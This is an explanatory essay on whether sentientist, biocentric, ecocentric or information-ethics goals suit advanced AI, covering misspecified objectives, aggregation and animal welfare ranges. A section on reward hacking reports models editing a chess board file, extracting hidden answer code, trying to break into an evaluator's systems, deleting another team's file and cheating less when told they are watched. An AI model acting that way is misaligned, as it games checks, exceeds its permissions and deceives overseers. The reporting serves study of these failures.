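# Sentientism, biocentrism, ecocentrism and information ethics as goals for advanced AI

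## What would it mean to give an AI goals that reach beyond humans?

Sentientism, biocentrism, ecocentrism and information ethics are four theories about which things matter morally for their own sake. Sentientism covers every being that can feel, biocentrism every living organism, ecocentrism ecosystems and species as wholes, and information ethics everything that exists. Philosophers developed all four as ethics for people. They bear on artificial intelligence because of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the right aims. Most proposed solutions take human wishes or human welfare as the aim. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, a machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Korecki (2024) quotes this line in *Biospheric AI* as an example of how narrow the field is. The narrowness would matter most in a superintelligence,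 an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, because it could change animals' lives and the planet's surface as thoroughly as it changed human society.

### Mattering for its own sake

A moral patient is a being or thing whose interests or good count morally for their own sake. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has this status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its use to anyone. A wild plant that yields a medicine has instrumental value. It also has intrinsic value if it would be worth keeping even without any use.

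Anthropocentrism gives humans priority in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) separates a strong form, on which only humans have intrinsic value, from a weak form, on which other things have some but human interests nearly always take priority. Even a strong anthropocentrist can object to someone kicking a dog. Immanuel Kant, for example, argued that cruelty to animals hardens people toward one another. Pollution is wrong on this view because it harms people. Some environmental philosophers think arguments of this kind give nature all the protection it needs and work better in politics than claims about nature's own worth.

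The classic challenge came in 1973 from the Australian philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan. Routley imagined the last man alive after the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. He asked whether the man has done anything wrong, given that no human will ever miss them.

Routley thought the last man plainly acted wrongly. According to Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, Routley used the example to test a principle of freedom that he took to be at the core of Western ethics: people may do what they wish provided they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man meets both conditions, so if he still acts wrongly, the principle is false and any ethics built on it needs replacing.

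Later writers often read more into the example than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Routley explained the wrong by appealing to the intrinsic value of the things destroyed. Lamb finds no explicit appeal to intrinsic value in the 1973 text, and points to a repair Routley suggested there, which would rule out acts that would harm other people if they were around. Routley called this repair "none too adequate". The example is also compatible with weak anthropocentrism. With no humans left, there are no human interests to outweigh the trees, so even a slight value in the trees is enough to make his act wrong.

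The intuition is also open to doubt. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to compare two worlds that no one would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and held that it was still better for the beautiful one to exist. Lamb recounts that by 1912 Moore had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

If an AI's objective counts only human interests, the last man's world gets the same score before and after the killing. The AI would have no reason to leave a forest standing once no human would benefit from it.

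Routley returned to the subject in 1979 with the philosopher Val Routley in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*. They look for a trait that could justify drawing the moral line at the human species. It would have to belong to all properly functioning humans, including infants, and to no non-humans. It would also have to explain why anything lacking it may be treated as a mere instrument. They consider about thirty candidates, from tool use and language to a sense of shame and the ability to make jokes, and reject them all. They reject rationality because many people lack it if it means logic and proof, and many animals have it if it means solving practical problems. They also ask why reasoning should be the requirement rather than the ability to mix concrete. Their argument is only against drawing the line at the human species, and gives no reason to draw it at feeling, life or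 anywhere else in particular.

### Four places to draw the line

Sentientism is the view that all and only beings capable of good or bad experiences are moral patients. Its best-known defenders, the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, argue that the interests of all such beings should be weighed equally, whatever their species. On this view, a river or a rare orchid has value only through its effects on sentient beings.

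Biocentrism is the view that every living organism has a good of its own that deserves respect. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that people can benefit or harm an animal, a plant or a microbe whether or not it is conscious, and that all organisms have equal worth. Others, such as Robin Attfield, agree that every organism matters morally but rank persons higher.

Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems, species or the biosphere have value as wholes. It began with a 1949 book by the American forester Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they tend to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

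Information ethics is Luciano Floridi's theory that every entity, described as an information object, has some minimal moral worth. This includes glaciers, paintings and databases as well as people. Floridi considers the destruction or impoverishment of these objects an evil. He calls it "entropy", but uses the word in a different sense from physicists.

Sentientism and biocentrism both give moral weight to individuals. Among the creatures now on Earth, sentientism extends concern from humans to all animals that feel, and biocentrism extends it further to all organisms, so neither excludes anyone the narrower view included. A computer program that could feel would be an exception, because a sentientist would have to count it and a biocentrist might not. Leopold's ecocentrism aims to preserve the community, which can do well while many of its members do badly. It is therefore not simply the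 next expansion, though Leopold made it sound that way. In a line quoted in the course notes *Leopold's Land Ethic*, he wrote that the land ethic "enlarges the boundaries of the community" to include soils, waters, plants and animals.

Suppose a herd of white-tailed deer is eating a forest faster than it can regrow. A sentientist will worry about how much the deer would suffer from a cull and from starvation. A follower of Taylor owes respect to each individual deer and sapling. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in an early and uncompromising defence of Leopold, held that a cull is a duty if the good of the whole community requires it. Critics quickly pointed out that the same reasoning applies to people, and Callicott later revised his position. Floridi's information ethics gives some claim to individuals and wholes alike, because it counts the deer, the saplings, the forest and everything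 else as information objects.

### A goal, a limit or a disposition

Even if we knew what matters, we would still have to decide what a machine should do about it. A theory of value can be built into an AI as a quantity to maximise, as a limit on what the system may do while pursuing something else, or as a disposition acquired in training. Philosophers already draw part of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts valuable states of affairs, which people should promote, with valuable entities, which people should respect.

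In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute mentions the welfare of all sentient beings and the fitness of ecosystems as two goals that a programmer might set an AI to maximise from the start. A system with such a goal scores every future it can reach and works toward the one with the highest score. A strong optimiser will sacrifice anything the goal omits or slightly misstates if doing so raises the score, so humans are safe only as long as the highest-scoring future includes them.

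If an AI that plans freight routes is limited by a rule against destroying habitat, it still looks for cheap freight, but only among the routes the rule allows. The rule doesn't require it to restore meadows or stop people from paving them. In symbols, a maximiser picks the action *a* with the highest *V*(*a*), where *V* is value as the theory defines it. A limited system picks the action with the highest *U*(*a*), where *U* measures success at some ordinary task, from among the actions whose harm *H*(*a*) stays under a threshold. A machine that does nothing scores badly on *V* but satisfies the limit, as long as *H* counts only the harm it causes. This is largely why the same theory can be dangerous as a goal and close to harmless as a limit.

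In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki takes the cautious option, a minimal rule that AI should not harm the biosphere. A fuller version would make the biosphere's long-term flourishing the goal, but Korecki thinks it is much easier to tell what damages the biosphere than what makes it flourish. Korecki also worries that an AI following the minimal rule might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere. That follows only if "do not harm" has turned into "minimise harm, whoever causes it", which again gives the AI a quantity to optimise. Korecki answers instead that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it protects them as well. This answer is weaker, because Korecki also says that death as such need not harm the biosphere.

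Limits can also fail, by being too strict or too loose. A biocentric rule that protected every organism would forbid disinfecting a wound. A looser rule has gaps that a capable system trying hard to complete its task may well find.

A disposition isn't specified by a formula. Baum describes "bottom-up" ethics, in which an AI picks up its values from the agents around it, roughly as children do. A chatbot trained to care about animals might mention the hens' welfare when a customer asks for the cheapest eggs. But nobody has written down how much a hen counts, so nobody can look up what the chatbot would do with more power. The values an AI learns this way also depend heavily on who teaches it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities from the Twitter users who talked to it most.

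The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "cynical anthropocentrism", on which people have human-centred reasons to think day to day as though nature mattered in itself, because people who think that way take better care of what humans depend on. For the same reason, a developer could train an AI to treat nature as though it mattered in itself without believing that it does.

### Baum's three choices

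Whichever of these forms a theory takes, someone has to decide who counts (standing), how to identify what is good for them (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). Baum set out these choices for an AI that follows society's ethical views, where standing means having one's views included. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, extends them to interests, which suits creatures that have welfare but no ethical views.

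Baum gives the everyday example of a self-driving car that must choose between driving fast and saving energy when its passenger expresses no preference. According to a study Baum cites, programming alone can vary a vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13%, a large amount across a global fleet. The car drives fast if only its occupants have standing, but slows down if everyone who lives with the pollution has standing too. Future generations would add to the case for slowing down, and animals that cross roads also have a stake.

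Suppose the car's owner is an environmentalist who likes to speed. A car that records her driving will learn to go fast, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy. Engineers could easily build either car, and either set of values could arguably be called her real one. Her case is not unusual. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how far people discount the future. The rates ranged from minus 6%, at which a future loss counts for more than a present one, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing.

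Values are harder to measure outside our species. Cows cannot answer questionnaires, and although researchers can watch them and scan their brains, inferring a cow's values from the results requires assuming a lot about what it is like to be a cow. Plants have no brains to scan, and rocks have almost no behavior to observe. Someone has to speak for them as a proxy, and the choice of proxy may decide the outcome.

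Aggregating preferences can go wrong even when only three people are choosing a driving route. Suppose one ranks the motorway over the coast road over the forest road, another ranks coast, forest, motorway, and the last ranks forest, motorway, coast. Two out of three prefer the motorway to the coast, two out of three prefer the coast to the forest, and two out of three prefer the forest to the motorway, so majority voting produces a cycle. Weighing the strength of each preference can break the cycle, but then someone has to compare strengths between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. Including non-humans adds a problem of numbers, because bacteria would win if every organism had an equal vote, and whoever made the most copies would win if every AI had one.

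Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, even though it may be cleverer than they are. Before a system can learn values, someone must decide whose values it will learn, how it will learn them and how it will combine them. The system can revisit these decisions later, but only by the method it started with. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, since women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The comparison shows that a starting answer need not be final, but also that those left out depend on those already included, and hens are in a worse position than women were because they cannot campaign.

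Baum gives the example of robot farmhands. Robots that learn their values only from humans, however intelligent they are, could carry on the cruelty of factory farming, or worsen it if they learn from managers rather than from farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learn from the livestock might treat them better, and in the extreme case might conclude that the animals should go free.

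Moret makes the same point about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would agree it wanted if it knew more and thought longer. CEV avoids listing values in advance, but consulting only humans already settles who has standing. Everyday methods can also settle this without saying so. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that value alignment approaches tend to rely on combining many people's values, often implicitly.

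The choices also create incentives to manipulate the AI. If an AI follows the combined values of society, anyone who can change society can steer the AI. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* lists fertility policy and genocide among the possible means. If the AI counted each animal individually, a farmer could steer it by breeding more chickens.

Programming the goal in directly does not avoid these decisions. A programmer who tells an AI to maximise welfare still has to decide whose welfare counts, including whether to count future generations and copied AIs. Baum thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the AI learns its ethics or starts with them. Some AI theorists expect all superintelligent beings to arrive at the same values. If they did, there would be no conflicting views left to aggregate, and the starting choices might not affect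 the outcome. Baum replies that nobody can count on this in advance.

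## How does a slightly wrong goal lead to a very wrong result?

Once a designer has made Baum's three choices, the AI has a quantity to increase. That quantity is almost always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer values. A hospital may track waiting times as a proxy for good care, since shorter waits usually accompany better care. But if managers' pay starts to depend on waiting times, they have a reason to shorten waits in ways that don't help patients, and waiting times become a poor measure of care.

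In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. Goodhart's law, the popular and more general form of this observation, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Perverse optimisation is scoring highly on a stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version involving superintelligence and called it perverse instantiation. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* retells an example in which someone asks an AI to make a person smile, and it manipulates the nerves of the person's face. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12* notes that the worst failures of this kind leave no chance to try again. They also presuppose a great deal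 of success, because only an extremely competent agent could cause them.

### The literal genie

Most moral theories have well-known counterexamples. *The singularity and machine ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests such theories as goals for machines by asking the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie. The genie will return in fifty years, take one set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe forever. It can reshape the world by methods no human would think of, and it follows its instructions literally, without using common sense to interpret what they leave out.

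If told to maximise pleasure, the genie uses all its resources to build copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one perfect experience. Limiting the goal to human pleasure doesn't help much. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so the genie could rewire people to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless on the ground. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it finds that people's desires conflict, and that rewriting them is easier than building a world to suit them.

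A reader horrified by the universe of tiny minds might conclude either that someone wrote the theory down badly or that the theory is false. A hedonist who believes that only pleasure matters has no reason to call the outcome perverse, since the genie followed the theory. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people value things besides pleasure. Better wording can't fix a false theory, so anyone who wants to give an AI a moral theory needs to know whether the problem is the wording or the theory itself.

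### Ten goods and a budget of 100

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a mathematical answer to how wrong a goal has to be before things go badly, for goals that leave out some of what matters. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. The world can hold only so much of them together, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the features, and the robot keeps raising its score on that goal. Each feature has a minimum possible level.

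Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the process would not have settled, because the robot could score higher by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise something it does count.

Suppose true value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of ten goods, and there are 100 units to divide among them. The best split gives each good 10 units, for a total value of 10 × √10, or about 31.6. An optimiser whose goal includes only one of the goods puts all 100 units into it, which gives a true value of √100, or 10.

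But that goal was very wrong, because it missed nine of the ten goods. An optimiser with a slightly wrong goal, which misses only one good, puts 11.1 units into each of the other nine and reaches a true value of 30, a loss of about 5%. The loss is small because the missing good cannot fall below zero.

Now suppose the robot can run the tenth good into debt, and each unit of debt lowers true value by one. With a debt of 44, it has 144 units to spend and puts 16 into each of the nine goods it counts. Its own score rises to 36, while true value falls to −8. With a debt of 125, its score rises to 45 and true value falls to −80, even though its goal is no more mistaken than before.

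Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which losses like these grow without limit. The goods must share a budget so that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes it bad. Diminishing returns on each good, as with the square roots, typically meet this condition. At least one omitted good must also have a low enough floor. Value then eventually ends up below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. If the goods don't compete, or if every omitted good has a high floor, the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

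How the goods combine also matters. If true value in the example were the product of the ten goods, leaving one out would reduce that value to zero. Human lives and ecosystems are like this in at least some respects, since extra food does not make up for having no water.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but give it a goal that covers only revenue and engagement. True value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair. The early rise is worrying because designers who check the results at that stage will think the goal is good.

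Testing a weaker system can mislead in the same way. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed goals in four simulated settings. Some of the goals listed the right things but weighted them wrongly, for example by giving a traffic controller too much reward for short travel times and too little for low emissions. With some of the nine goals, the agents' behaviour suddenly got worse as they became more capable.

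A goal can also go wrong by rewarding a means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal and, after reaching the goal, spends a long time away from both. If the reward gives even a little credit for the intermediate state, the agent can get the most reward by staying there for ever. Similarly, an AI that gets some credit for planning nature reserves might keep planning them and never open one.

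In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive the minimum information about a designer's wishes that a very capable AI would need for a fixed goal to be safe. This minimum, in bits, has the form *D*/*p*, where *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer and *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. When *p* is small, the goal has to cover a huge number of safe outcomes, because most of them will be unreachable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

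The designer can patch any single failure after spotting it, but cannot list them all in advance. The main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but people generalise far more freely. The problem may therefore be easier than the bound implies for a system that can generalise about values as people do.

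### Four failure patterns

The simplest pattern is neglect. If something the goal doesn't measure competes for resources with something it does, the unmeasured thing falls to its lowest possible level, even if the AI isn't hostile to it. For example, an AI with the goal of producing as much timber as possible has no reason to leave dead trees standing for woodpeckers.

A goal that adds up units of value also gives an AI reason to mass-produce whatever yields a unit from the fewest resources, and the genie's tiny minds are the extreme case. Suppose that one kind of being yields a unit of value for every 100 units of resources, and another kind yields the same for 99. The AI will use all its resources to make the second kind. There are no diminishing returns to favour a mixture, so a difference of 1% decides what fills the world.

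Replacement happens because existing beings use up resources, and a goal that counts only total value gives them no special claim to go on existing. Dairy farmers replace a cow when a younger one would give more milk for the same feed. An optimiser would do the same to people if it could get more value from the land, energy and matter they use. Rewriting people's desires is a milder form of replacement, in which their bodies survive but the AI replaces the wishes it was supposed to fulfil.

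Errors of sign or scale can make the result worse than no goal at all. If an animal's life is slightly worse than no life, but the AI rates it as slightly better, the AI will create as many of these animals as it can. An error of scale, such as a misplaced decimal point in the weight of one species, can likewise misdirect all of the AI's resources.

Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that has an arbitrary goal. The random robot falls over, which is useless but harmless. The superintelligent one rearranges the world to suit its goal, and may make it unrecognisable. They add that an AI that maximised the exact opposite of what its designers wanted would, in typical cases, produce a much worse result than the robot with an arbitrary goal.

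### How current models exploit flawed rewards

In machine learning, reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models could not win fairly, these rates don't carry over to tasks they can do.

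*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a milder example from training. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, so it built a reward model, a program that scores answers. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

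Exploits can also make a test almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

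The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with explicit limits on what they were allowed to attack, and used another language model to look for violations. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. A configuration mistake made one exercise impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

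Other comparisons point to training as a cause. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that the rate at which models exploited flaws ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, did so only 0.6% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this difference as suggestive because it comes from a single comparison within one model family. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's readiness to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

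The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is neglect on a small scale, because the task mentioned free space and the other team's work was in the way.

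### Models that understand what we meant

Today's language models have a good deal of common sense, which Muehlhauser and Helm's genie lacks. They learn about human purposes from vast amounts of text, then from further training on examples and feedback. Someone who asks one to make people smile will probably get a joke, without anyone first having to write a complete formula for happiness. According to Marklund and colleagues, a trained model is not explicitly optimising a fixed goal when people use it, although it might still behave as if it were. On this view, the genie was a reasonable worry about machines with hand-written goals but is a poor guide to the models companies built.

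Muehlhauser and Helm also distrusted machines that learn ethics from cases, because a machine can learn the wrong lesson from its examples. They retell a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Rogero cites a documented medical case, in which models trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. Those systems were trained only on images, so they could not learn why anyone wanted to find tanks or pneumonia, whereas language models are trained on text about both.

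However, a model can understand what its users want and still do something else. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reports, models exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts at a task. When the instructions told them to use only methods the designer likely intended, they did so in 95% of attempts. AISI found that some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and more so as training went on.

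Recent improvements are real but hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative results in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the test measured behaviour. The extra line may have helped the model understand what the task was for. Or the model may cheat less when it knows that someone is checking, in which case tests will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

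Even a model that reliably did what people meant would have trouble with the four theories. Almost everyone agrees about what it means to win at chess or make someone smile, so a model can learn the intention from text. But people who want an AI to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings disagree about whether a universe full of tiny, blissful minds would be very good or very bad, so on that question there is no shared intention for the model to learn.

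## Could an AI pursue the welfare of all sentient beings?

Sentientists disagree about the tiny, blissful minds because they disagree about what has value. Some hold that good feelings matter wherever they occur, so more bliss is always better. Others hold that value lies in the beings who have the feelings, and that nobody may sacrifice one being to increase the total amount of bliss.

Jeremy Bentham gave sentientism its best-known statement in 1789. He observed that a grown horse or dog reasons better than a newborn baby, and wrote that the question about animals is "Can they suffer?" In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer called weighing interests equally "equal consideration" and pointed out that it doesn't require equal treatment. A slap that barely bothers a horse would badly hurt a baby, so slapping the baby is worse, but a blow that hurt the horse as much as the slap hurt the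 baby would be equally bad. As utilitarians, Bentham and Singer think the right act is the one that produces the greatest total balance of good over bad.

The American philosopher Tom Regan agreed in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that animals matter for their own sake, but he objected to adding up welfare across individuals. He compared the beings in a utilitarian's sum to cups holding a liquid. The utilitarian values only the liquid and will break a cup if that leaves more liquid overall. Regan held that the beings themselves have value, and have it equally, if they are "subjects-of-a-life" with beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of their own future. He was confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify. On this view it is wrong to kill a healthy dog in an experiment even if the results would save a thousand other dogs.

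Regan's theory mainly restricts what an agent may do to others, whereas the utilitarian form gives an AI a quantity to maximise. That quantity can be written as *V* = Σ *p* × *r* × *x*, summed over all beings. The term *p* is the probability that a being can feel anything, *r* is its welfare range, an estimate of how good or bad its experiences can be relative to a human's, and *x* is how well its life is going, from −1 at the worst to +1 at the best. A person in good health scores 1. To use the formula, an AI needs values for all three terms for every being its actions affect.

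### Which beings can feel?

At 26, Kate Bainbridge developed a brain inflammation that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors assumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported that she had felt pain and tried to hold her breath to escape it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) uses her case to show what can happen when people assume that someone feels nothing.

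Scientists do not agree on what produces feeling, so Birch asks whether a being is a "sentience candidate", which is easier to answer than whether it is sentient. A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to design precautions. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Spiders, snails, nematode worms and insect larvae are "investigation priorities", which might plausibly be recognised as candidates after further research. Shrimps of the suborder Dendrobranchiata, which includes the most commonly farmed species, are also investigation priorities.

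In April 2024 a group of biologists and philosophers took a similar position in the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reports that they found "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. According to Scientific American, they also wrote that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect an animal is irresponsible. More than 280 researchers signed at first, and the total later reached 480. An opinion article in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research.

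Neither Birch nor the Declaration gives a value for *p*, and Birch doesn't need one. He wants citizens' panels to judge which precautions are proportionate, and a panel can support the ban on octopus farming that he suggests without agreeing on how likely octopuses are to suffer. A maximiser has to use a number. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, puts the mean probability that bees are sentient at 47%, with a 90% interval from 4% to 91%.

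Digital minds are even harder to assess. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, ranging from whether a system is carbon-based to how well it solves visual puzzles. For most of these indicators, experts estimated how likely each system was to have the property. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. It went against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways* acknowledges that the results also depend heavily on how much weight each perspective gets.

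Opinion is also divided about newer systems. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that frontier AIs are conscious. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness belongs to living systems rather than to computation. This disagreement could soon matter because there may be so many digital minds. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* mentions a projection that hundreds of millions could exist by the early 2030s. If there were 300 million, each with a human welfare range and a 1% chance of being conscious, their expected welfare would count the same as that of 3 million people.

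Birch also warns of a "gaming problem". A language model trained on human writing can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any, so such descriptions are poor evidence. He would look instead for deeper features of how a system processes information, which are harder to fake. But this advice assumes that the investigator wants to know the truth. An AI that is rewarded for every being that passes a test of sentience has a reason to build whatever passes with the fewest resources. If the 206 indicators became its target, it might build many machines that had the indicators but felt nothing.

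### How much can a chicken suffer?

Suppose a zookeeper can afford to improve either a lion's enclosure or a tank of ten lungfish. The philosopher Heather Browning uses this choice to show that even someone who cares only about animal welfare has to compare gains between species. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) proposes giving AI systems raw data on animals' movements, faces, stress hormones and, eventually, brain activity, on the grounds that humans who profit from animals interpret such data in their own favour. These data might well show that the lion is better off than it was last year, but it is less clear how they could show whether the lion would gain more than the lungfish, because stress hormone levels don't measure suffering on a scale common to both species.

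In 2023, Rethink Priorities published welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in, with the human range set at 1. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. They then considered what function these experiences serve. If pain and pleasure help animals learn or choose between options, for example, animals that learn and choose in more complex ways may have a wider range of feeling. The team searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits that might indicate a wider range, such as parental care and the ability to unlearn a habit that no longer brings a reward.

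The team scored the traits with several models, combined the results through simulations, and adjusted them for the probability that each species is sentient and for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. The median was 0.515 for pigs (with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.005 to 1.031), 0.332 for chickens (0.002 to 0.869) and 0.031 for shrimps (0 to 1.149). On these estimates, a shrimp might feel nothing or might feel slightly more intensely than a person.

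These figures compare the intensity of experiences at a given moment. A human life lasts far longer than a chicken's, so the figures don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer sums up the project's main result more modestly, saying that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the pain humans can feel.

The width of the intervals matters when someone acts on them. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a hen in a conventional cage is halfway down the negative part of her welfare range, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way down. If hens had a tenth of the human range, moving one from a cage to a barn for a year would be worth 0.025 years of healthy human life, so moving 40 hens would be worth one full year. The number of hens needed is 12 with the published median for their range, about five with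 the 95th percentile, and 2,000 with the 5th.

The usual objections would lower the figures less than one might expect. Rethink Priorities estimates that dropping its assumption of hedonism would cut them by at most about two thirds, because pain and pleasure matter on most other theories too. It also scored animals lower where evidence was missing, so gaps in the research don't inflate the results. But the choice of method can still change a figure a lot. In the book that grew out of the project, the mean for shrimps is 0.27, almost nine times the earlier median. The researchers consider their 2023 estimates the best available but call them placeholders.

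### Ten quintillion small weights

Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species* repeats a popular estimate that ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. BioNumbers' *Estimated number of insects on earth at a given moment* records an older figure of 10¹⁸ by the British entomologist C. B. Williams. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives the best recent estimate, based on measurements from about 500 sites. Its figure is also about 10¹⁹, with a range from half to twice that number, but it includes all land arthropods. More than 95% of those in the soil are mites and springtails, which biologists do not class as insects.

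If each of these animals counts for one billionth of a human, together they count for 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ (10 billion) human equivalents, more than the 8.2 billion people alive. Without the mites and springtails, fewer than 500 million human equivalents remain, about 6% of humanity. At this weighting, small arthropods therefore count for more than humanity only if we include mites and springtails, which are not in Birch's lists of candidates and investigation priorities.

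A billionth is also a very low weight. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for silkworms, the lowest among the 11 species it assessed, is two million times higher. Suppose an AI can either improve every human life by a tenth of the human welfare range or improve every land arthropod's life by a hundredth of its own range. The human policy is worth 820 million units. The value of the arthropod policy depends on the weight given to each arthropod.

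| Weight of one arthropod | Value of the arthropod policy | Policy the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 100,000 | Humans |
| One billionth | 100 million | Humans |
| One hundred-millionth | 1 billion | Arthropods |
| One millionth | 100 billion | Arthropods |

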